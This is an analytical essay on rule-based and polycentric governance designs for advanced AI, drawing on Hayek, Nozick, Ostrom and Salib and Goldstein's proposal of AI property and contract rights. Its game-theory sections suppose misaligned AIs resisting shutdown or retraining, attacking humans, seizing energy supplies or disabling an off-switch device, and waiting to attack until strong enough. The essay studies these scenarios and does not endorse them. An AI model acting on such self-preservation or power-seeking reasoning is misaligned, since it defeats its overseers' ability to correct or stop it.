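# Framework, rule-based and polycentric designs for a world with advanced AI

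## What problem do these designs answer, and what do they have in common?

Framework, rule-based and polycentric designs are proposals for living with advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and strategy. Anyone who plans for the arrival of such systems has some endgame in mind, a lasting arrangement of power and rules. Often the endgame specifies how the world should turn out, for example with a particular division of wealth or a set of values that every AI system serves. Framework designs and their relatives instead fix a few ground rules for everyone, such as a ban on force or a right to leave one's community, and leave everything else to the people and communities who live under the rules. The main ideas come from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), the philosopher Robert Nozick and the political scientist Elinor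 Ostrom, and writers on AI have recently taken them up again.

### Choosing an outcome or choosing rules

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two questions. The first is which state of affairs would be best in the far future, including what values should prevail and who should own what. The second is which institutions are most likely to lead somewhere good. They take up only the second, because clear answers to the first are hard to find and reasonable people disagree about them. The first question is hard for specialists too. The moral philosopher William MacAskill said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings looks like.

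Goldstein and Salib support their choice with a historical case. Karl Marx saw real dangers in early industrialisation, such as falling wages and the concentration of capital. He expected them to continue and concluded that only a post-capitalist society could escape them. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. The case shows that markets and elections can produce outcomes nobody could have planned for, such as the coal miner's successor becoming an ultrasound technician. It is a weaker guide to advanced AI, because the miner's successors still had labour that others needed, and people in a world with advanced AI may not.

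Leaving the outcome open also carries a risk. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, MacAskill warns that without a positive vision people will get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce, and he sees little reason to expect that to come near the best available outcome. He does not want anyone to design a utopia either, because earlier generations felt sure they knew the perfect society and their errors were obvious to their descendants.

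This is a practical question in late 2026 because some of the world's largest companies are racing to build AI that far exceeds the most capable humans in every domain, and MacAskill thinks that decisions during the transition could set the course of the future indefinitely. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has multiplied four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Even the lower rate multiplies it about a million times over ten years. The paper also reports that by September 2025 a model could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once. Both figures are a year old and neither measures judgement, but they bear directly on how much knowledge a single decision-maker can gather and use, and the case for rules depends on that. Timing also matters, because rivals will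 probably accept common rules more readily while none of them knows who will come out strongest.

### Dispersed knowledge

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) agreed that if somebody had all the relevant information, including what everyone wanted and what means were available, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of calculation. But no single planner ever has all this information. It is dispersed knowledge, held by many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces about their own circumstances, skills and wants.

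Much of the knowledge an economy needs is quite humble. A shipper earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that would tide a factory over an interruption. Hayek allowed that a well-chosen panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought this was only a small part of what was needed. The rest is hard to collect, because people must turn it into statistics before sending it to a central office. The statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. So the decision has to go to what he called the "man on the spot".

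But that person knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that such a person can get by with prices, and used tin as an example. Suppose that a new use for tin turns up somewhere, or that a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin economise on it without needing to know which of the two events occurred. The few people who know of the new demand shift supplies towards it, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from elsewhere. Soon the change reaches the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes, and the goods made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why and nobody gave an order. Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could have reached the same solution, and this concession matters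 a good deal for AI.

In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he went further and described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused. He compared it to a race, which nobody would hold if they knew the winner beforehand. He argued that people learn which things are scarce, and how valuable they are, only through competition, though economists usually take the stock of scarce goods as given. On this view, even a better collector of information would have no complete set of facts to gather. Nor can people simply report what they know to a government agency, because much of it is a knack for spotting certain conditions, which they can use only once prices show them what others want.

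Hayek admitted that nobody can test this directly. Where competition is worth having, no one knows what there was to find, so no one can measure how much of it the competitors found. He relied instead on comparing societies, and thought the history of civilisation strongly supported him. That is weak evidence by ordinary standards, since societies with and without open competition differ in many other ways. A more recent theoretical model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, gives some support to the idea that knowledge depends on people making their own decisions. In the model, a person who works out what to do also adds a little to what the community knows, and AI agents that supply recommendations replace that effort.

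### From ignorance to rules

Hayek believed that no one knows enough to design the outcome, and he compared two kinds of order to argue that we should instead fix rules and let people discover it. An organisation, such as a firm, serves one ranking of ends. Only its managers' knowledge can shape its decisions, and all its members have to work for the ends the managers set. A spontaneous order, such as a language, is a pattern that arises without design from many actors following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* compares an authority that decides the price of rice to one that decides what sound people should make to refer to rice. People in a spontaneous order act on their own knowledge and for their own purposes, even when those purposes conflict.

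The results of a discovery are unpredictable, so nobody can judge the rules by what they will deliver to particular people. According to the 1968 lecture, a rule-maker can at most aim to improve the prospects of a person picked at random. The only goal that everyone can share is the abstract order itself. Hayek held, in *Hayek on Kinds of Order in Society*, that people may be able to secure the general features of an order even though they cannot control the position of each element in it. He ended his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974; passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2015), by arguing that reformers lack the knowledge to shape society as a craftsman shapes an object, and should instead provide the right conditions for growth, as a gardener does.

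Hayek admitted some drawbacks to this argument. A market does not ensure that people's more important needs are met before their less important ones, and he compared each person's share to the winnings in a game of both skill and luck. He said less about a problem with the rules themselves. If nobody knows enough to design the outcome, perhaps nobody knows enough to design the rules either. He could reply that nobody designed the price system, since people stumbled on it and learned to use it. Ground rules for a world with advanced AI would have no such history, and somebody would have to write at least some of them in advance.

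Scholars disagree about whether a superintelligent planner would escape the knowledge problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a centre can own and process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry maintains that no computer could do the planner's job, because the information in prices does not exist until people trade. The designs matter either way, because if the planner fails, people still need a means of discovery, and if it succeeds, they need limits on whoever controls it. The economist Daron Acemoglu stressed the danger of such control in a column for Project Syndicate.

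### Four families of design

The designs differ in what each holds fixed. Designs in Hayek's family hold fixed the general rules about how anyone may act towards others.

Nozick's design fixes a right of exit and side-constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to others, no matter how much good breaking them would do. He called the result a framework, a minimal common order within which different kinds of communities form and people choose among them. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) surveyed writing by AI alignment researchers, effective altruists and neighbouring groups, and judged that this vision is arguably the closest they have to a consensus on a desirable future. That is one reader's impression of a small group of writers, but it helps explain why a libertarian idea from the 1970s keeps coming back.

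Designs in Ostrom's family set how authority is distributed. In polycentric governance, authority is spread across many centres that overlap, are partly independent and take account of one another. Goldstein and Salib mostly favour individual property, but they cite Ostrom to show that the users of a shared resource can sometimes govern it themselves.

MacAskill's viatopia belongs to the fourth family, which locks in the ability to choose later. It relies on institutions meant to keep many futures reachable until people know more about which is best.

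| Family | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What it assumes about enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct (Hayek) | How anyone may act towards others | People's ends, and who gains or loses | A public power applies the same rules to everyone and keeps within them itself |
| Side-constraints and exit (Nozick) | Limits on what anyone may do to others; the right to leave | The way of life inside each community | A minimal body can stop aggression and keep the exits open, and does not grow |
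| Overlapping authorities (Ostrom) | Many centres of authority that take account of one another | The rules that each centre adopts | The centres check one another, with no single body on top |
| Capacity to choose later (viatopia) | Conditions for a good later choice, such as a low risk of catastrophe | The destination | Something keeps these conditions hard to overturn; its form is still open |

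These families of designs can be combined. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread over many planets, some of which govern themselves with little outside input, while large regions agree on basic constitutional rules for peaceful relations. Broader levels of government would require less of their members. The arrangement would include exit, overlapping authority and general rules.

All four designs specify little about outcomes, but each needs its fixed part to hold against people and AI systems that would gain by breaking it. Each therefore depends on an enforcer, meaning whatever body, coalition or AI system makes the ground rules hold. The designs differ most in the assumptions listed in the last column of the table, none of which is safe to take for granted once AI has changed what attackers and enforcers can do.

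### What it means for a design to be stable

A design is stable if it can persist through shocks, competition and attempts at capture without abandoning its own ground rules. Much else can change, including who is rich and which communities exist. If a government survives an emergency by permanently suspending those rules, the design was not stable. Ramsahoye describes a future in which every community seals its borders against outside influence. Many cultures would survive, perhaps for a very long time, but Nozick's framework would have failed because nobody could leave. A stable design is not necessarily a good one, since bad rules can also last. The worst case is lock-in, where some values or institutions have become practically impossible to change.

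Five pressures seem most likely to make designs of this kind fail. One is the ease of attack. Goldstein and Salib's peaceful federation assumes that a small group cannot destroy its neighbours, but Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that wide access to very capable AI could lower the barriers to cyberattacks and advanced weapons.

Competitive selection works more slowly. Hayek himself called competition "a kind of impersonal coercion", because people whose income depends on the market have to imitate whatever succeeds. He meant this as praise, because imitation spreads improvements. But if the most successful way of living or doing business leaves little room for what people care about, competition spreads it even if everyone follows the rules.

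The enforcer's growth is another problem, because a body with AI good enough to detect and stop violations everywhere may also be strong enough to do whatever else it likes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly warn that concentrated economic power can turn into concentrated political power.

Bias is harder to see when a rule formally treats everyone alike. MacAskill worries that the resources of space will go by default to whichever country or company grabs them first, on a principle of "seizers keepers", which favours whoever already has the best rockets. Goldstein and Salib reply that owners trade, so resources eventually pass to those who can make the most of them, whoever held them at the start.

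The remaining pressure is to replace rules with commands. A general rule leaves people to decide how to act within it, and in deciding they use knowledge that is dispersed among them. With enough data and computing power, an authority could skip the rule and tell each person what to do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an example from the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell every store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples, leaving store managers to carry out the plan.

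## Could Hayek's rules of just conduct govern relations between humans and AI systems?

Hayek worked out the difference between general rules and commands most fully in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (three volumes, 1973–1979). The book explains how people who share no aims can live under one law. It bears on advanced AI because AI systems may develop goals their makers did not intend, and people would then have to deal with them much as they deal with strangers.

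### Grown law and made law

Hayek called a spontaneous order a grown order, or *cosmos*, and an organisation a made order, or *taxis*. He thought each had its own kind of law. A grown order runs on rules of just conduct (*nomos*), such as the rule against theft, which limit how people may treat one another whatever their aims. An organisation runs on *thesis*, law that assigns tasks and makes sense only in light of the organisation's purposes, such as a statute that sets up a tax office and instructs its staff. Hayek accepted that a government needs both, but he objected that parliaments passed both as "law", which made it easy to direct private people as if they were staff.

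In Hayek's account, grown law comes largely from judges. When two people's plans conflict, a judge asks what each was entitled to expect, given the practices they both relied on, and puts into words a rule that people had mostly been following already. The philosopher Gerald Postema, in *Nature as First Custom*, explains why Hayek thought this possible. Hayek saw a rule as a disposition to recognise a pattern and respond to it. A person can have that disposition without being able to state the rule, just as children speak grammatically long before they can explain any grammar.

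Rules of just conduct are general. They name nobody and apply to an unknown number of future cases. They are also end-independent, meaning they serve no particular purpose of the lawmaker and people with different aims can all follow them. Most are negative. They forbid certain ways of treating others and seldom require action, though duties between family members are an exception. Each rule must also be consistent with the others. A judge who doubts one rule takes the rest as given and asks whether everyone could follow the doubtful one without creating new conflicts. This test can expose a bad rule, but it can't be used to derive a whole legal code from scratch.

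Property, contract and tort (the law of wrongs such as injury and trespass) govern most dealings between strangers. Property settles who decides about which things. Contract lets people change those rights by consent, and tort makes anyone who violates them pay compensation. A farmer and a miller can therefore do business without agreeing about religion or what the flour is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hayek compares law of this kind to a stable ecological niche, in which people can work out their own strategies and the government does not compete with them. Hayek also approved of Adam Smith's warning to planners who move people about like chess pieces, since every piece has "a principle of motion of its own", as an AI system with its own goals would.

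### Can a general rule still oppress?

The historian Ronald Hamowy argued in 1961 that Hayek's earlier book, *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), had relied too heavily on the generality of laws to protect freedom. A law can name nobody, apply to everyone and still take away most of their freedom, as a ban on leaving the country would. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) that a regime could persecute or even enslave people through laws that were clear, public and announced in advance.

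Hayek conceded some of this in 1960. He thought general rules had seriously restricted everyone's liberty only where religion was involved, and that oppressive rules would be rare as long as they also bound the people who made them. That safeguard fails when lawmakers are happy to live under the rule or when it doesn't burden them.

His best reply is in the later book, where a rule of just conduct must apply to everyone, concern conduct towards other people, and fit the rest of the rules. A law compelling everyone to worship fails the second requirement because it settles no dispute between people. Hayek made an exception for societies that believe a supernatural power will punish the whole group for one member's sins. Slavery fails the third requirement because a rule that lets one person own another conflicts with the rules that protect each person's domain.

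The argument about slavery works only if the slave already counts as a person under those other rules. If every rule in a legal system treats some group as property, the rules are consistent with one another. The law now treats AI systems as property, and Hayek's test cannot show whether it should. He did see that law that had evolved gradually could go wrong in this way. He observed that one party had largely shaped the rules between master and servant, and between landlord and tenant, and he thought legislation should correct such rules.

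### Why present law sets humans and AIs against each other

Salib and Goldstein propose a correction of this kind in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. They cite Hayek only for the idea that prices carry information, which here would show people what kinds of work AIs will pay for. The parallel with his rules of just conduct is therefore an interpretation of their proposal. Their own reason for the proposal is human safety, and they leave aside whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

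The proposal concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and have moderate power. Moderate power is the wide range between low-power systems, which people can reliably control, and high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity. An AI in this range has some chance of escaping control but would run a real risk in a fight.

Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the police and courts will back the company. The company benefits from the replacement, but everybody bears the risk that the AI will retaliate. The AI cannot achieve its goals once someone has switched it off or rewritten it, so it has reason to resist and to attack anyone who might help the company.

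Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An attack by either side aims to disable the other permanently, because a weaker attack invites a counterattack. In the table, each cell gives the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
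|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 3,000 by also holding back and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing by holding back and 1,000 by attacking. The AIs get more by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both.

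The exact payoffs matter less than their order, which depends on the assumptions that the winner takes what the loser would have used, fighting destroys resources, a side that attacks has an advantage over one that only defends, and war destroys the most when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

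Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Protecting them from the worst treatment helps only a little. Suppose the law forbids companies from deleting an AI or rewriting its goals, but lets them make it work constantly for human ends. In the article's example, an AI that obeys under this law gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get 3,500.

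This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but humans would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. They would have to give it more than 1,000 to stop it fighting and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone, so no split would work. Protections of this kind also require humans to give something up and bring them little in return, so an AI has reason to doubt that they will last.

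### How trade changes the payoffs

An ordinary sale can also be a prisoner's dilemma. In the article's version, buyer and seller get 3 each if both perform and 1 each if neither does. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Without a court, both cheat, or they never bargain at all. Under an enforceable contract, the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs, so each side gets 2 when only one performs, and performing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does.

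Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans and AIs trade in ordinary goods and services, because a contract never to destroy each other might leave no court to hear the claim after a breach. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, which it could then use for its own goals. The AI would need property rights, because otherwise its owner could take its earnings, and tort rights, because otherwise people could force it into a bargain by threatening to damage it.

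A sale earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000. But the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks, since an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. In the article, repeated trade turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which peace can hold.

The figure of 1,667 depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker gets 5,000 in total however late it attacks, as though it lost everything it had earned by trading. If it could keep those earnings, it would attack as soon as future trade was worth less than 5,000, no matter how much it had already earned. It would also gain more by attacking a trading partner that had grown rich.

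The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That holds only when the discounting is slight. If a player values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, a player could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but with one sale a month the limit is below 1 per cent. So peace depends on how much the players trade in a year, compared with what an attacker would seize.

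Even large gains from trade do not make peace certain. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade to each side. With the payoffs above, an AI does better to trade only if it puts the chance that humans will also trade above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9 per cent when *V* is 5,001, 50 per cent when *V* is 6,000, and about 9 per cent when *V* is 15,000. Salib and Goldstein are right that very large gains favour peace, but gains only just above 5,000 would do little to secure it.

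They therefore want the law to act as a signal as well as an incentive. If humans grant rights before AIs are strong enough to attack, they give up value they could have taken by force, which makes their peaceful intentions easier to believe. On this view, the best time to grant rights may be as soon as an AI can use them to its own advantage. An AI that gets them earlier could be exploited, as when customers talked chatbots into absurd discounts. The law lets children cancel most of their contracts to protect them from similar exploitation.

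However, they weaken this signal when they answer the worry that early rights would be hard to take back. They expect that if some AIs did something terrifying, humans would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not prevent this. An AI that had kept every contract could then lose its rights because of what a different AI had done, whereas a rule of just conduct would penalise only the AI responsible.

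There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But an AI might be able to copy itself and manage permanently without humans, while the groups in these studies could not copy themselves or expect to manage permanently without each other.

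### Do the conditions for such rules hold?

The proposed rights fit Hayek's description well in that they are end-independent. An AI that wants only to discover prime numbers could use the same contract law as a hospital. But the rights are less general than he wanted, because Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely and to keep their activities private. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek accepted special rules for a class of people if those inside and outside the class both saw the distinction as justified. Humans have an obvious reason to want a limit on copying. An AI might accept one in exchange for being trusted, but nobody can rely on that.

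Contract law also depends on unwritten rules, such as what counts as a reasonable delay. In Hayek's theory, as Postema explains it, people come to share such rules because they live in similar surroundings, form patterns in similar ways and imitate one another from infancy. AI systems trained on human writing pick up many of the same patterns without being told them, much as children pick up grammar, but they may go wrong in unfamiliar cases. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which an AI learned to collect apples, as well as shields that protected it from monsters. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Similarly, an AI could follow commercial custom in every familiar case but depart from it in an unfamiliar one where any human trader would see that the custom still applied.

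Courts also have to know who the parties are, which is harder with software than with people. If an AI signs a contract, makes a thousand copies of itself and breaks the contract through one of them, a court would have to decide which copies owe the damages and which own the original's savings. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but they suggest that copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. That description suits a two-player game, but one party may then do most of the world's work, and humans would be bargaining with a near-monopoly. If there are many AIs with different goals, they are more like the parties the law usually deals with, but one of them can start a war that the others did not want.

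The law has solved a version of this problem for corporations, which have no bodies and whose members change. A corporation is a legal person with its own assets and must disclose information about itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might have to log what they use computing power for and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A public register could build on this by tying each legal AI to a set of weights and a pool of assets. It would be less reliable than a company register, because an AI could quickly move to other computers over the internet and might not have human directors who could be sent to prison.

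Prison would mean little to an AI unless it also took away time or resources. Salib and Goldstein propose to threaten the AI's ability to pursue its goals, by taking its money or barring it from certain kinds of business. They therefore think rights have to come before duties. Once an AI owns something, the law can match the size of a penalty to the seriousness of the offence. They would also set some penalties by how much an offence helped the AI towards overwhelming power, because secretly gathering weapons might harm nobody until it was too late.

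Such penalties depend on an AI caring about what it can do later. They would do little to deter an AI that needed only one more week to reach its goal, or one that expected its developer to replace it soon. An AI with almost no property would have little to lose, like a human debtor who cannot pay. The threat works best against prosperous AIs with long-term plans, which would also be the most dangerous if deterrence failed.

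### Would AIs come to own nearly everything?

If AIs can own property, and they outwork and outthink people, most wealth may eventually pass to them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion essay on the economics of the proposal, answers that governments can tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether humans or AIs own them. It adds that AI rights would raise economic growth enough to make up for the share that AIs take.

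The argument about growth rests on a comparison with forced labour. Workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent anything. They also cannot move to where their work is worth most. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best models do research for its competitor Anthropic. The essay cites research which found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 per cent. This is weaker evidence about AI than about people, because a landlord could not change what a serf wanted, whereas a developer can retrain an AI and keep the version that works hardest. The comparison applies to AI only to the extent that training fails to remove an AI's conflicting goals. The essay predicts that training will fail in this way, and argues that surveillance would be a costly substitute for wages.

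In the essay's next scenario, AIs end up consuming half of everything. Humans would still be better off once the economy was more than twice the size it would have been without AI rights. If the rights added two percentage points to growth each year, that would take about 35 years. But the essay gives no reason why the AIs' share would stop at half. If it reached 99 per cent, the economy would have to be more than a hundred times the size, which at the same rate would take well over two centuries.

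Redistribution could close the gap sooner, but only if governments could still collect taxes from the owners of most of the world's wealth. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they suggest forbidding AIs to invest in political influence. A tax on AI wealth would probably depend on such a ban.

Hayek would have been less troubled by the inequality itself. He held that only conduct can be just or unjust, and he dismissed social justice as a mirage. But he accepted a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not earn one in the market, who in this setting might be nearly everybody. His rules of conduct do not settle who receives the first property titles.

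### Can the stronger party discard the rules?

In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a rational species too weak to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought we would owe these creatures gentle treatment, but they could have no property or claims of justice against us. Humans would be in the same position relative to a sufficiently powerful AI.

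Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails at that extreme. If the first candidates for rights already have overwhelming power, they write, "We are dead either way." But they argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong before it could ignore what it would lose in a war. It would need to be almost certain of winning with few losses, and so quickly that humans could not destroy the resources it wanted.

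They give the example of a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so any split that gives both more than that is better than war. If the AIs instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 76 per cent and humans 4 per cent. There would still be a peaceful bargain that both preferred, but it might leave humans with only slightly more than 4 per cent, so the threat of war can keep the peace while doing little to protect what people own.

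The gains from trade might also restrain a strong AI, and they can last even if it is better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on prime numbers. But this works only if the AI is short of something people do not need. An AI short of computer chips can pay people in energy or medicines, but one short of energy is competing with people for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

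Trade could also stop protecting anyone before it ends entirely. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful equilibrium needs a game with no fixed last round. If both sides could foresee a date after which human work would be worthless to AIs, neither would have a reason to keep the peace in the final round. Knowing this, they would have less reason to keep it in the round before, and the same reasoning could undo the agreement in each earlier round.

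The model also treats humanity as one player, although the people who gain by breaking a rule are often not the ones who are harmed. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, whose inquisitors kept the assets they seized from Jewish merchants, even though the seizures drove away foreign trade and impoverished the country. A company or government that could profit by expropriating AIs might do the same, and the AIs might then retaliate against everyone.

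Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become overwhelmingly powerful. It could trade peacefully for years, buy what it needed and then attack when humans no longer had any chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war would come almost at once, so in their model rights can only delay it. This depends on their assumption that peace without rights is practically impossible. If people could keep such an AI under control for long enough to build a safer one, granting it rights might delay war until they could no longer win.

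Salib and Goldstein also propose legal duties to stop AIs from gathering too much power, including a ban on improving themselves without human oversight. But AIs might grow stronger faster than the humans who have to enforce these duties, so they suggest that humans also invest in defence. One example is an off-switch that works only some of the time, which might still deter an attack. They also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans lost a war. Humans could manage without those chips much more easily than AIs could. But an AI that knew about the device would have good reason to disable it first.

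## Are general rules still needed if AI can issue a command for every case?

Hayek's main argument for his rules of just conduct was that no lawmaker knows enough to do better by giving each person an order. Some legal scholars expect AI to supply the missing knowledge, and a few expect general rules to disappear once it does.

### Rules, standards and microdirectives

Legislators usually regulate behaviour through either a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, settles in advance what people must do. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", states an aim, and a judge decides afterwards whether somebody's conduct met it. Rules are easy to follow and apply, but they produce the wrong result in some cases. Standards can fit every case, but people may not learn what the law required of them until it is too late to comply.

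On a road where drivers can see 100 metres ahead, a legislature might want every driver to be able to stop within that distance. A car moving at speed *v* travels *vt* during the driver's reaction time *t*, and another *v*²/(2*μg*) while it brakes, where *μ* is the grip of the tyres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An alert driver who reacts in one second on a dry road (*μ* = 0.7) can stop in time from speeds up to about 69 miles an hour. For a tired driver who takes two seconds on a wet road (*μ* = 0.4), the maximum is about 48. A fixed limit of 60 therefore slows the alert driver unnecessarily and lets the tired one drive too fast to stop in time.

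"Drive reasonably" avoids both mistakes in theory, but neither driver can be sure what a court would call reasonable. Montana tried such a standard in the 1990s. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* recounts that the change led to a great deal of litigation, and that the state's Supreme Court struck down the law because it gave drivers too little notice of what they had to do.

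Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), argue that lawmakers will soon be able to avoid this choice. The legislature states a goal. Software predicts which conduct would serve that goal in every possible situation and turns the predictions into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call microdirectives. When someone faces a legal choice, the software sends them the command that fits. On the road above, one dashboard would show 69 and the other 48, and no judge or legislator would need to do anything more.

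| | Fixed limit | "Drive reasonably" | Microdirective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the speed | The legislature | The driver, then a judge | Software, from the legislature's goal |
| When | Before anyone drives | After the drive | During the drive |
| Alert driver, dry road | 60 | About 69, if the court agrees | 69 |
| Tired driver, wet road | 60 | About 48, if the court agrees | 48 |
| What others know in advance | The limit for everyone | Roughly how a careful driver behaves | The goal, but not the speed |

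Simple systems that issue a command for each case already exist. A traffic light that senses queues and adjusts its timing gives drivers a command for that moment. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) adds the example of the takedown notice under American copyright law, which demands that a website remove particular material. A city sets the goal of its traffic lights, but copyright holders choose which files their software flags, and they have little reason to worry about flagging too many.

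The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat would tailor the law to the person as well as the situation. Courts now judge negligence by how a reasonable person would have acted. In *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016), they proposed that the required level of care should vary with each person's skill and riskiness, and in their book *Personalized Law* (2021) they extended the idea to areas such as consumer protection and age limits. An exceptionally skilled surgeon would have to meet a higher standard than an average one, and a consumer who understood a product well would get fewer mandatory warnings about it.

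Ben-Shahar and Porat compare tailored legal commands to personalised medicine, which spares patients a uniform treatment that suits few of them. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, reply that a doctor treats one patient, whose health doesn't improve because others get the same treatment. Law serves a whole community, which often needs its members to act alike or be treated alike. They give the voting age as an example. A single age shows that the community refuses to rank its members' judgement before giving them political power. A personalised test would rank them, even though adolescents mature at different rates and software might one day judge each person's readiness to vote better than age does.

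### What better prediction takes from Hayek

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek wrote that the case for individual freedom rests chiefly on everyone's unavoidable ignorance of most of what their welfare depends on. If people knew everything, including their own future wants, he thought "there would be little case for liberty". The book also compares a general law to a feature of the landscape, which people can take into account as they pursue their own plans.

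If the case for freedom rests on ignorance, a machine that reduces ignorance weakens that case. The driver on the wet road used to be Hayek's "man on the spot", the only person who knew how slippery the surface was and how tired he felt. Sensors in the car can now measure the grip of the tyres, and tired people judge their own tiredness poorly. In this case the knowledge is no longer dispersed, and a lawmaker who relies on the driver's judgement gets a worse result.

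Even critics of tailored law accept it for some purposes. Drink-driving laws set the same blood alcohol limit for everyone, although some people drive badly below it and others drive well above it. The law uses a fixed limit because police can measure blood alcohol, whereas a direct test of whether someone was "unduly dangerous" would leave too much to the officer's judgment. Endicott and Yeung imagine software that watches how each person is driving and detects impairment directly, which would serve the law's purpose better than either a fixed limit or an officer's opinion. They see possible privacy problems but no objection in principle.

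Hayek's argument that nobody could fit the law to each case is no longer enough to defend general rules. It fails where people agree on the goal, instruments can measure success, and the future resembles the past closely enough for software to learn from it. Road safety often meets these conditions, but much of business, science, politics and private life does not.

### Other people's plans and new ideas

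A microdirective helps the person who receives it, but other people also need to know how that person will act. With a fixed speed limit of 60, a haulage firm can plan next month's deliveries. If each van's limit depends on the driver's sleep and the morning's rain, the firm can predict only a range of speeds. The problem is worse over longer periods. A bank that makes a ten-year loan to a factory wants to know what the law will require of the factory in year nine, but it can't know this if a machine won't compute the command until then.

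Some cases require uniformity. Endicott and Yeung point out that it would be absurd to decide for each driver whether to keep left or right. But they also note that uniform behaviour can cause congestion, as when everyone takes the same popular route, and that a system directing cars along different routes could reduce it. A central system can therefore replace a shared rule by planning for everyone. It can do this for traffic because cars on a road network interact in a limited number of ways. For the bank and the factory, it would have to plan the rest of the economy too, which revives the dispute over whether any planner could do so.

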